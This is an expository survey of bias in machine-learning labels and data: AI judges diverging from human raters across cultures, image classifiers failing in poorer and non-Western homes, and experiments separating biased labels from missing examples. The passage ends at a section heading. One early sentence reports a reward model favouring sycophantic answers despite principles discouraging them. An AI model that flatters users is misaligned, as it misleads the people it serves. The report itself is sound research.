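In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three vision-language models judged which of two images showed stronger evidence of a value, or whether the two were about the same. Pairs of people agreed 54 percent of the time (kappa 0.30) and pairs of models agreed 74 percent of the time (kappa 0.55), but the kappa between the models' majority and the people's majority was only 0.15. Most people rated 30 of the 60 image pairs about the same, while most models did so for only 5. Judging reliability by agreement would mean trusting the models more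 than the people, and the method of Dawid and Skene could lead to the same mistake. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also warns that using several judges does not guarantee reliability.

Judges can also score too high for some groups and too low for others, which makes their scores biased labels. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five judges with representatives of five African communities, who rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture. For Luo stories, the judges' scores correlated with the representatives' scores at 0.82 to 0.89. The judges gave Xichangana stories scores in the 60s, while the representatives gave them 24.5 on average. Two judges scored Kikuyu stories about 15 points too low. A developer who used these scores for training would have little reason to improve the Xichangana stories, though they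 needed it most.

Some errors that judges miss are hard to describe in guidelines. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers marked errors in 1,050 model answers written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One story presented the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals. No judge found more than 48 percent of the errors that the native speakers had marked. Judges did better when they were given definitions of the kinds of error and a few examples.

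Other instructions have worked less well. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that telling a judge to rate as a member of a particular group shifts all its ratings up or down, in a direction not reliably tied to that group's views. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to choices Gemma made under written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, and the reward model still favoured sycophantic answers.

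It is harder to say whose judgement a model has learned. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, had five American and five Chinese annotators rate 626 generated pictures of food, clothing and buildings. The Americans agreed closely with one another and the Chinese annotators fairly well, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. The average rating of six AI judges was close to the Americans' on American pictures and to the Chinese annotators' on Chinese pictures. Over all the pictures, the judges' ratings were closer to the Chinese annotators' (1.03 points away on a five-point scale) than to the Americans' (1.37 points).

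The judges rarely gave any picture a 1 or a 2, so they tended to match whichever group gave higher ratings. On most of the disputed pictures that was the Chinese group, so matching it does not mean that the judges had learned Chinese tastes. On average, the Americans rated American pictures 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, the Chinese annotators rated them 0.85 points lower, and the judges rated them only 0.16 points higher. Asking the judges to answer as an American helped somewhat, but they still leaned towards the Chinese ratings of Chinese pictures. Showing them sample ratings, even Americans' ratings, strengthened that lean.

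*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that three chatbots' advice on personal dilemmas was on average 0.76 points more individualist, on a five-point scale, than survey answers from the users' countries. The gap was largest for Nigeria, while for Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey answers. Western raters or the text the models learned from could have caused this pattern, and the study does not separate the two. Lee and colleagues likewise had no access to the training data or raters behind their six judges. Settling the question would take an experiment like that of Ali and colleagues, with the same model trained on different people's ratings. For most commercial models, only the companies that make them could run it.

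## Why image classifiers fail outside the countries they were trained on

An image classifier can perform poorly in a country even if the annotators of its training data all agreed and made no mistakes. Much of the problem starts before anyone labels a picture, when developers choose search terms and decide which photographs to keep.

### From an English word to a wrong answer

Most public image datasets began with a list of English words, as DeVries, Misra and colleagues explain in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). Collectors took nouns from a source such as WordNet, a database of English words, and searched a site such as Flickr for photographs tagged with them. The nouns became the classes, or possible labels. If a family in Lucknow tagged a wedding photograph only in Hindi, the search missed it and no annotator saw it. The choice of search words limited which photographs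 could get a label, just as a bank's loan decisions limit which applicants can get one.

A classifier trained on such a dataset has to choose from the same list. It gives each class k a score sₖ and usually turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K)),

where K is the number of classes. Suppose there are only three classes, and a picture of an Indian bridegroom scores 0 for "bridegroom", 1 for "academic gown" and 2 for "chain mail". The probabilities are then 9, 24 and 67 percent. If every score were 10 points lower because the picture resembled nothing in the training data, the probabilities would be exactly the same. They always add up to 100 percent, so something on the list has to win even when nothing on it fits.

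In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures online that matched certain labels, including "bridegroom", and came from a community they identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet was likely to mistake the bridegrooms in these pictures for chain mail, and it labelled others as cloth, an academic gown or a vestment.

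The ImageNet shares given earlier, 45 percent American and 2.1 percent Indian, come from the same study and cover only the pictures that Shankar and colleagues could trace to a country. China supplied 1 percent, although China and India together had more than a third of the world's people. Open Images, a collection of about 9 million pictures, had a similar imbalance. Of the roughly 2 million that could be traced, 32 percent came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60 percent.

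Shankar and colleagues mapped which parts of the pictures had most influenced the classifier's answers. In every case they examined, the maps highlighted the face rather than the clothes, which suggests that the classifier did not mistake embroidery for metal links. A shortage of Indian bridegrooms in the training data is a plausible reason for the errors, but it doesn't explain why the classifier labelled them as armour.

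A classifier trained on Open Images recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia more consistently than those from Ethiopia and Pakistan, though for some other classes the country made little difference. These comparisons may understate the problem. People in Hyderabad used web search to find photographs, and the researchers used another image classifier to pick out the photographs from other countries, so pictures that such tools can't recognise were unlikely to be included in the test.

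### Household photographs from 54 countries

DeVries and colleagues took their images from Dollar Street rather than from web search. For that collection, photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each household's income. The researchers tested six systems on 117 kinds of household item: the February 2019 versions of commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a network trained on public data. They counted an answer as correct if human annotators judged that any of the system's top five guesses matched the label.

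Accuracy was about 10 percent lower for homes with monthly incomes under $50 than for those with more than $3,500. (The paper's introduction reverses this, but the results section is clear.) Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. All six systems did worse on poorer homes, so the cause is unlikely to be one company's carelessness.

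The systems' wrong answers suggest two reasons they fail. First, the same kind of object can look different in another country. For soap in a Nepalese home, the guesses included cheese, bread and other food. Second, objects can appear in unexpected surroundings. For soap in a British home, the guesses included sinks, faucets and a soap dispenser, so the bathroom was probably a useful clue. That clue is missing when a toothbrush is photographed in a home without a bathroom.

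### Adding local photographs

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, at $1.08 per picture. They used the 61,940 photographs to test CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP correctly identified 85.8 percent of the objects from Europe and 78.7 percent of those from Africa. The gap was much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised over 88 percent of European fences but only 60 percent of African ones, and it often mislabelled Asian houses as religious buildings.

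Ramaswamy and colleagues then trained two simple classifiers on image features from an existing network. One used 38,353 pictures from ImageNet, and the other used the same number, of which 29,820 came from GeoDE. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on GeoDE photographs that were in neither training set.

| Training pictures | Africa | East Asia | Europe | Average of six regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
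| ImageNet only | 62.7% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet and GeoDE | 86.7% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 87.8% |

Accuracy rose by 24 points in Africa, but it also rose by 20 points in Europe, even though ImageNet already had plenty of European pictures. Most of the gain therefore probably came from training on the same kind of photograph as the test used, since snapshots that people take on request look different from pictures on the web. The gap between Europe and Africa, which narrowed from 7.2 points to 3.3, is a better measure of what geography contributed.

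Two further checks support a real but smaller effect. On Dollar Street photographs of 13 kinds of object, average accuracy rose from 60 to 69 percent, although it fell for dustbins and stoves. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added photographs from one region at a time, accuracy rose more in that region than in Europe, and it was still rising when they ran out of photographs.

### Classes that do not fit everywhere

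Adding more photographs of an object does not help a classifier name it if the object has no class. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) took the 100 rarest objects they could identify in Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and looked for them in the class lists of seven well-known datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes covered 8 of the 100, and 34 appeared in none of the seven lists, though a few may be listed under another name. ImageNet also has classes that people in Hyderabad could hardly find examples of in their own community, such as "infielder", a baseball position.

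Even where a class exists, its English name determines which pictures a search returns for it. DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for English nouns and then for their Hindi translations. They found results that looked clearly different, though they showed only samples and did not measure the difference. Still, this means that even a perfect translation of a class list would not make its pictures representative.

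People may also disagree about what a class includes. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked for photographs of stoves, they received too few until the instructions explained that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface counted. Some Dollar Street labels describe an object's use. "Refrigerator" can refer to the pots and pans that a poor household uses to keep things cool, so a system that correctly answers "pot" is marked wrong.

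In the study by DeVries and colleagues, annotators decided whether such an answer counted as correct, and all of them were in the United States. Someone who has never seen a cooling pot might well mark "pot" as an error. The researchers looked through examples and concluded that this effect was very small, but they had no annotations from other countries for comparison.

Nwatu and colleagues estimated how often the objects in Dollar Street's photographs have names that differ from their labels. A language model wrote a short description of the purpose of each of 270 kinds of item, such as "provides a place to sleep". A vision-language model then described each photograph, and another language model picked out the object that served that purpose. People checked some of the results and corrected 1,458 names. On average, 38 percent of the photographs under a label showed an object with a different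 name.

That figure is not an error rate. A language model determined what counted as a mismatch, and language models' judgements can share errors, as those of AI models that judge pictures do. Many of the mismatched labels are also reasonable, such as "bed" for a straw mat that a family sleeps on.

Nwatu and colleagues asked CLIP to find the photographs that belonged to each label, first by name and then by purpose. For a label with 200 photographs, they counted how many of CLIP's 200 best matches were right. Describing the purpose narrowed the accuracy gap between photographs from richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a newer model from Google. The photographs and models stayed the same, so the wording must have made the difference.

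The narrower gap is less impressive because CLIP found fewer of the right photographs overall when searching by purpose than by name. A search for an object that cleans dishes, for example, returned dishes and cutlery. Using the name and purpose together worked better. It clearly improved results for poorer homes and made them slightly worse for richer ones.

Road vehicles also differ from country to country. In *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*, Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024) took models trained to find and outline road users in and around Germany and tested them on photographs from six continents. The models often labeled African minibuses as cars, and they mistook thin-wheeled motorcycles in Africa and Asia for bicycles.

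The researchers then scored the models again, treating cars, buses and trucks as one class and merging bicycles with motorcycles and riders with pedestrians. For the five classes with large differences between continents, this removed between 10 and 90 percent of the variation in how well the models outlined objects, depending on the class and the model. Often, a model had found the vehicle but mislabeled it. Nair and colleagues suggest using broader classes when a model is used far from where it was trained. This would suit a self-driving car that needs to avoid minibuses better than a city that wants to count them.

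### Learning from captions instead of classes

Vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP do away with the fixed list. They learn from web pictures and the text that accompanies them, so the caption serves as the label and whoever wrote it serves as the annotator. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, x, and another turns a caption into a list of the same length, y. Their product x·y measures how well the two match. For each pairing of a picture with a caption, SigLIP's loss is

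log(1 + e^(z(b − t x·y))),

where t and b are numbers that the model learns, with t positive. For a picture and its own caption, z is 1 and the loss falls as the match improves. For a picture and someone else's caption, z is −1 and the loss rises. To classify a picture, a developer writes down any class names and takes the one that matches best.

A developer can add "tawa" to the list of labels at any time, but the model will recognize one only if its training data included pictures of tawas with useful captions. Many developers keep only pictures with English captions, which limits what the training data includes.

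Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of that choice in *No Filter*. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of the same web collection: pictures with English captions only, pictures with captions in any language, and that second set with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version and kept everything else the same, including the 10 billion examples each model saw. The table gives average accuracy.

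| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Everyday objects (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |

Training only on English data gave better results on ImageNet, the test that developers most often report, but worse results on all three of the more diverse tests. The English-only model also mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Canada's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal.

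The English-only model correctly identified household items in 62.4 percent of photographs from the richest homes and 29.9 percent of those from the poorest, where income was at most $200 a month. Training on translated captions from all languages cut this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. It also lowered accuracy for homes in North America and Europe.

Some of that loss was avoidable. Because every model saw the same number of examples, those trained on all languages saw fewer English ones. Pouget and colleagues also trained a model on the translated data for most of the run and then switched to English captions. It scored 70.3 percent on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only model, and 45.9 percent on landmarks, 2 points better. Starting with English and switching to global data gave a worse trade-off.

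### Why most of the income gap remained

Removing the language filter closed only about a sixth of the gap between rich and poor homes. One reason is that removing a filter can only add pictures that are already on the web, and people in the poorest homes probably put few there. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 100 billion web pictures with no language filter. English accounts for 35 percent of it and Japanese for 9 percent. Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, accounts for 0.27 percent and Swahili for 0.05 percent.

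Collecting more pictures of the same kind hardly changed the income gap either. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 1, 10 and 100 billion different pictures, keeping the total amount of training equal. For the largest model, the income gap on Dollar Street was 32.2, 33.0 and 32.1 points. The gap grew slightly for the middle model, from 29.7 to 30.4, and shrank noticeably only for the smallest, from 32.5 to 29.0. Their conclusion that more data reduces disparities is true of the differences between world regions on GeoDE, but the evidence for income is weak.

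The extra pictures taught the models something about poorer countries. After seeing ten labelled examples from each place, the middle-sized model could identify where a Dollar Street photograph came from 41.7 percent of the time when trained on 100 billion pictures, compared with 35.9 percent when trained on 10 billion. The largest model improved by a similar amount on this task, but its accuracy at naming the household items rose by only about 1 point. A model may therefore learn what a Burundian kitchen looks like without learning the names the test expects for the things in it.

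ImageNet's English class names are part of the problem, because both research teams matched 96 kinds of household item to ImageNet classes to score models on Dollar Street. Suppose a model names objects correctly 60 percent of the time in both rich and poor homes. Suppose also that a tenth of the labels in rich homes and half of those in poor homes describe an object by its use, and that the test counts every plain name for those objects as wrong. The model then scores 54 percent in rich homes and 30 percent in poor ones. These proportions are invented, but they show that a large gap can appear even if the model recognizes objects equally well in both.

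Photographs from low-income regions may also be harder to classify. Nair and colleagues cite an analysis of Dollar Street which found that unfamiliar textures and partly hidden objects contributed to the poor results there. GeoDE's photographs are much easier in this respect because its instructions required a well-lit, unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the picture. Everyone who took part also had a phone with a camera. Good results on GeoDE are therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work in the poorest homes.

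None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. Nwatu and colleagues' wording experiment suggests that the names matter a good deal, since changing them narrowed the gap by 6 to 11 points without new training. Removing the language filter narrowed it by 5 points, though the two studies measured the gap differently.

### Where captioned pictures come from

Much larger datasets have since replaced ImageNet for training, but they are still heavily skewed toward a few countries. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three widely used collections of pictures with English captions. They selected captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and kitchens, and used a language model to identify the country each one referred to. Of the captions that named a place, 48 percent referred to the United States, the United Kingdom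 or Canada, 3.8 percent to African countries and 1.8 percent to South American countries. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so its share of these captions was about a fifth of its share of the world's population.

The number of pictures from a country correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82) and far less with its population. Captions in other languages shift the skew towards the places where people speak them. For example, South America's share was 26.4 percent among pictures with Spanish captions. This helps explain why filtering out captions that aren't in English does damage, and why removing the filter adds more pictures from some regions than from others.

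These shares are uncertain because more than half of the captions named no place, including 83 percent of those for kitchens in the largest collection. Someone in Ohio who posts a picture of their own kitchen has little reason to mention the United States, while a visitor to Kenya may well mention Kenya. If so, the true American share is higher than the share estimated from captions.

A picture taken in a country may also show little of how people live there. Pouget and colleagues looked through a multilingual test set and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of its pictures from outside the West. Of 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 were of cars. Basu and colleagues found that Norway's pictures outnumbered Mexico's but were less varied, because most of the Norwegian ones showed mountains, scenic views and bridges.

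Developers discard much of the image-text data they collect, commonly by having CLIP score how well each picture fits its caption and keeping the best matches. Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English pairs chosen this way with 5 billion chosen at random. Models trained on the filtered pairs did better on ImageNet and similar tests but worse on culturally diverse ones. A filter trained mostly on Western pictures may well give a low score to an accurate caption for an object that was rare in its training data.

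Translating captions before filtering them improves accuracy. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), training on the best-scoring 30 percent of translated captions raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 points on average, and by 5.5 points in Africa, compared with training on the best-scoring 30 percent of untranslated captions. The caption writer's language also matters. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) reports that speakers of different languages mention different things in their captions, as well as wording them differently. Developers who translate English captions into Hindi will therefore miss some of what Hindi speakers would have mentioned.

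The skew also affects models that generate images. Basu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on one of the three collections, for photographs of things in particular countries. The cars it produced for India tended to be old and dilapidated, though the photographs of Indian cars in its training data varied widely. Underrepresentation can't be the whole explanation, since the cars it produced varied less than the ones it was trained on.

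### What has improved

Models have become much better at recognising ordinary objects from different parts of the world. On GeoDE, CLIP was right 82.8 percent of the time in 2023, with a gap of 7.1 points between its best and worst regions. In 2025, the largest model that Wang and colleagues trained was right about 95 percent of the time, with a regional gap of 2.7 points, which leaves little room for further progress on this test.

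For household items in the poorest homes, there is no comparable improvement. The gap on Dollar Street was 32.5 points for the English-only model of 2024 and 32.1 for the largest model of 2025. DeVries and colleagues reported a much smaller gap in 2019, but they gave each system five guesses and let people decide what counted as a match. The later tests allowed one guess from a fixed list, so the larger gaps do not mean that things have got worse.

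Most tests of newer models use harder questions. *Pothen* (2026) tests whether models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 can tell where a cultural object comes from. *NormViz* (2026) compares 21 vision-language models on pictures that involve social norms in 16 countries. One model, Molmo 2 8B, scored 5.0 percent on the main measure but 30.1 percent when it also received written descriptions of the pictures. Much of that model's difficulty was therefore in understanding the pictures.

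*ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness. It asked six models which of two answers to a question from an international values survey was closer to the typical view in each of 13 countries. The models were right 72.8 percent of the time when the answers were written and 62.6 percent when they were shown as pictures. Guessing would have given 50 percent. The best model with pictures, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 70.2 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 66.6. The models did worse with pictures even when they could tell which answer each picture stood for.

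These results show that models released in 2026 still have difficulty connecting pictures with what they have learned about a country. The results don't establish whether the models can name the objects in a poor household. *ValueGround*, for example, uses the same AI-generated pictures for all 13 countries, so it can't test whether a model recognises a Kenyan stove less reliably than an American one.

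### Missing pictures or biased labels

The classifier labelled Indian bridegrooms as chain mail because Indian weddings were underrepresented in its training data. People had checked ImageNet's labels, and there is no sign that anyone had labelled the bridegrooms that way, so the error did not come from an annotator's mistake. Adding more correctly labelled pictures of Indian weddings would probably help. The shortage did begin with a decision about labels, because collectors searched in English, but that decision affected which pictures they found, not whether the labels were correct.

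Whether "refrigerator" is the wrong label for a clay pot used to keep food cool depends on what the label is meant to record. If it should name the object, the label is wrong, and this error is much more common in photographs from poor homes than from rich ones. That is label bias, and adding more photographs labeled the same way would not fix it. If the label should record what the object is for, it is correct, and the problem is either a test that counts "pot" as an error or a model trained on only one kind of refrigerator.

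Minibuses combine both problems. Nair and colleagues point out that similar vehicles in Europe may carry the label "car". Suppose European annotators call nine in ten large vans cars and the rest buses, while African annotators call eight in ten vehicles that look the same buses. If 5 percent of these training pictures come from Africa, the share labelled "bus" is

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.135.

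Vans that look alike can have different correct labels in Africa and Europe. A model that can't tell where a picture was taken will label all of them cars. Adding African pictures changes its answer only once they make up more than 57 percent of the total, and the model then mislabels nine in ten of the European vans. No mixture of pictures works for both places. Pictures of bridegrooms don't create this conflict, because nothing in Ohio that looks like a Hyderabad bridegroom has a different correct label.

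The conflict disappears if the picture shows where it was taken. A model could then learn that a large van is usually a bus on a street in Lagos and a car on a street in Munich. A group-revealing feature helped to spread the bias in the clinic, but here it makes the model more accurate. Training on global data seems to make such features easier to use. With 25 labelled examples from each country, Pouget and colleagues' English-only models identified the country of a GeoDE photograph 23 percent of the time, and their models trained on translated global data did so 37 percent of the time.

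Missing pictures seem to be the main cause of the regional gap for common objects that have the same name everywhere. The gap roughly halved when Ramaswamy and colleagues added local photographs, and it is small in models trained on the whole web. For the poorest homes, the labels are probably a bigger cause, because adding far more pictures made little difference, while changing the words helped immediately. Developers can often tell which problem they have by looking at the model's wrong answers. A model that labels a bridegroom "chain mail" needs more pictures of weddings, but if it labels a cooling pot "pot", the test may be all that needs improving.

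## Biased labels compared with missing examples

Photographs from poor homes are scarce and often have labels that fit them badly, so it is hard to tell from them which problem does more harm. To separate the two effects, researchers can remove members of a group from one copy of a dataset and change the group's labels in another, then train a model on each copy and test both models on unaltered data.

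### Removing people or flipping their labels

Ceccon and colleagues compared biased labels with missing examples for eight pairings of a dataset and a disadvantaged group. They either removed a random share of the group from the training data or changed a share of its positive labels to negative. A positive label was always the one that helps the person, such as a good credit rating or a diagnosis of a disease that needs treatment. The models did not receive group membership as an input. The table shows how far the disadvantaged group's true positive rate fell below the advantaged group's, averaged over ten runs.

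| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income over $50,000): women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult: unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Compas (no reoffending): Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime (low violent crime): non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
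| Folktables (employment): people who are not white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German (good credit risk): people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH (disease on chest X-rays): women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin tumours): people with very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

In Adult, a set of American census records, flipping 20 percent of women's positive labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman. Only 11 percent of the women had a positive label, meaning they earned more than $50,000, so the flips changed only about 2 percent of women's records.

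Those few labels matter because, like the missed diagnoses in the clinic, they raise the true probability needed for a positive prediction. If the model can recognise the group, this threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625 for its members. The share of high-earning women that the model identified fell from 53 to 40 percent.

Removing people at random has no such effect. As in the clinic, a model that is not given group membership learns a weighted average of the two groups' recorded rates for people with the same inputs. Removing members of one group changes only the weights, so the average stays the same if the two rates are equal, whereas flipping that group's labels changes its rate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* likewise reports that random removal had no effect on fairness measures in synthetic data, except in degenerate cases.

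The large datasets also retained many members of a group after most were removed. Removing 80 percent of the women from the chest X-ray data still left about 2,300 for training, so the result is weak evidence about a group that starts with 100 members. But the number of women left can't explain why the gap rose only to 0.06 when every woman was removed.

In Adult, removing all unmarried people from the training data even narrowed the gap, and the model identified 37 percent of unmarried high earners instead of 29 percent. About 45 percent of married people in the data earned over $50,000, compared with 7 percent of unmarried people. A model trained only on married people therefore predicts higher incomes. It presumably also misclassifies more unmarried low earners as high earners, so the narrower gap does not mean the model is better for unmarried people overall.

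Ceccon and colleagues conclude that when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training, but the evidence for this is weak. With 20 percent of positives flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight pairings, but the difference was larger than the spread between runs only for unmarried people. About half of that difference existed before any labels were flipped.

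### Why Compas and Folktables barely moved

Flipping labels widens the gap most when the inputs reveal a person's group. Ceccon and colleagues measured how much the inputs reveal by training a second model to predict the group from them. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The four pairings with the largest gaps after flipping all positive labels had scores from 0.93 to nearly 1. Compas scored 0.69 and Folktables 0.68.

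A model that can't tell who belongs to the mislabelled group spreads the error to everyone. In the Compas data, flipping all of Black defendants' positive labels barely changed the gap between Black and white defendants, but the model identified far fewer of the people in either group who did not reoffend. The share it identified fell from 68 to 7 percent among Black defendants and from 85 to 22 percent among white defendants. Another kind of model, a support vector classifier, identified none in either group, so its gap was zero.

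The damage was much smaller on Folktables, probably because the mislabelled group was smaller. Suppose a model cannot tell the groups apart and their true positive rates are equal. Flipping every positive label in a group that makes up a share w of the data then multiplies the recorded positive rate by 1 − w, so the true probability needed for a positive prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.50/(1 − w). That would be 0.56 for Folktables, where people who are not white make up 11 percent of the data, and 0.83 for Compas, where Ceccon and colleagues put the disadvantaged group at 40 percent.

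*Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a test that removed features from Adult one at a time, starting with those most closely related to gender. The score for predicting gender from the remaining features fell from 0.93 to 0.56, and flipped labels widened the gap less and less. The results cover only the gap, so some of the improvement may have come from worse predictions for men, as the Compas results suggest.

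Medical images show a similar pattern. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) relabelled 25 percent of one group's positive cases as negative in eleven pairings of a dataset and a patient characteristic. In pairings where the score for predicting a patient's group from the image was below 0.9, neither group had a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Where the score was higher, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy and the other group was mostly unharmed.

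Biased labels also encourage a model to learn group membership, because membership now helps predict the label. Jones and colleagues found that models trained on the altered labels encoded more information about group membership when the images revealed more about it. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant link between the two.

Correct labels for everyone else do little to protect a small group from label bias if the model can recognise that group. In the mammogram study, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, the researchers took patients with one category of dense breast tissue and relabelled 30 percent of them as not dense. They first did this only for images from Fujifilm machines, which made up 2.7 percent of the data and which a model could identify perfectly. The true positive rate fell from 0.92 to 0.75 for those images and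 hardly changed for the rest. When they relabelled patients within a random third of the images, which no model could tell from the others, the rate fell by less than one percentage point. In both cases they set the model's cut-off using clean labels.

### What artificial damage leaves out

Ceccon and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean only that they added no bias to the test data. The Compas labels record arrests, and software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports. If the NIH labels understate disease in women, the gap of 0.01 in the first column of the table is wrong.

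The injected damage is also simpler than real damage, because patients rarely go missing from a dataset at random. If most ill patients go to another hospital, the model underestimates the rate of illness even though every label is correct, just as the bank's loan records gave too high a rate of repayment. Missing examples can therefore do the same damage as biased labels when the chance of being missing depends on the target.

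In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) removed a group's positive and negative cases at different rates in some runs and flipped labels in others. With either change, many methods designed to make models fairer became less accurate and less fair. Logistic regression with no fairness correction was often more stable.

Biased labels can also widen a gap between groups when the bias was not created for an experiment. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) trained models to outline breast tumours on MRI scans, using 349 patients from each of three age groups. With radiologists' outlines as labels, the models' average overlap with the correct outline was 0.73 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.77 for the oldest group. Training on outlines from an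 automated tool, which was less accurate for younger patients, widened the gap from 0.040 to 0.066. The researchers tested each gap for statistical significance but not the difference between the gaps, so the evidence of widening is only suggestive.

Including equal numbers of patients from each age group had not closed the original gap, and neither did giving each group the same mix of easy and hard cases. Tumours in the younger patients were 66 percent larger on average and varied more in size. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the younger patients' cases were harder, and more patients or better labels would not necessarily remove that part.

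### When more data widens the gap

A developer who finds that a model works badly for one group often collects more data. Li and colleagues tested what happens when the new labels are also biased. They started with five women and five men from the Adult dataset and added one labelled person at a time, up to a limit of 200, using five methods to choose whom to add. They treated recorded income as a biased label for an invented target, such as the income people's skills deserve. They created this target by changing the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until women's positive rate matched men's.

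The model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against recorded income, but less accurate for women when measured against the target. As more data came in, the first gap narrowed and the second grew.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design. A model that reproduced every recorded label would be right about all the men and wrong about the roughly one-fifth of women whose labels Li and colleagues had changed. With ten examples, the model makes many mistakes about everyone, and each improvement in predicting recorded income brings it closer to that unequal result. The gap could therefore grow because predictions for men improve, without predictions for women getting worse.

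The biased labels also misdirected data collection. One method repeatedly checks which group the model serves worse and collects more examples of that group. When it used recorded income, it could identify men as that group. Another method, which picks the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, looked the fairest of the five when measured on recorded labels but was the least fair when measured on the target.

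Li and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,471 tweets, each of which about ten crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not. As a deliberate worst case, they trained on the label from whichever of a tweet's workers was most biased against African American English. Adding tweets seemed to reduce the difference in accuracy between dialects, but the difference increased when they measured accuracy against more careful majority labels. Those majority labels come from the set of 25,000 tweets in which Sap and colleagues had found a link between dialect and the label "offensive". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the majority labels may also be biased, in which case they have probably underestimated the problem.

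### When missing examples matter

These results are consistent with the failures of image classifiers outside the countries that supplied their training pictures. Random removal did little harm in most of the experiments because the model could learn nearly the same rule from the people who remained. A temperature of 39°C means fever in both women and men, so a model that learned to detect fever only from men's temperatures would also work for women.

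Missing examples matter when a group's inputs differ in ways relevant to the label. Children's bones have growth plates, bands of cartilage near the ends that can look like breaks on an X-ray. If a model is trained to find fractures using only adult X-rays, its training data contains no growth plates, and it may report a fracture in a healthy child. The misread photographs of Indian bridegrooms are probably another case.

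Leaving a group out of the training data can do little harm even when a model can tell the groups apart. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, yet removing all the women reduced performance only slightly, presumably because most signs of disease look similar in both sexes.

Missing examples also matter when the same input calls for different labels in different groups. Doctors usually diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin is below 13 grams per decilitre in men and below 12 in non-pregnant women. A model trained only on men would wrongly classify a woman with a reading of 12.5 as anaemic. As with the minibuses, adding the missing group to the data solves this only if the inputs reveal who belongs to it.

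Li and colleagues note that African American communities have reclaimed certain derogatory terms, which remain offensive when outsiders use them. A classifier for tweets needs examples of both uses and some clue to who is speaking. But if the annotators don't know the dialect, adding more tweets with those words will only teach the classifier to flag them more consistently.

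## Why tests that use the same labels miss the bias

A classifier that has learned to flag harmless tweets in African American English will do well on its test if the same kind of annotators labelled the test tweets. The same doctors, crowd workers or police records usually supply the labels for both training and test cases. A high score then shows that the model agrees with the labels, even where they are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is likely to go undetected for this reason.

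### The patient example, scored twice

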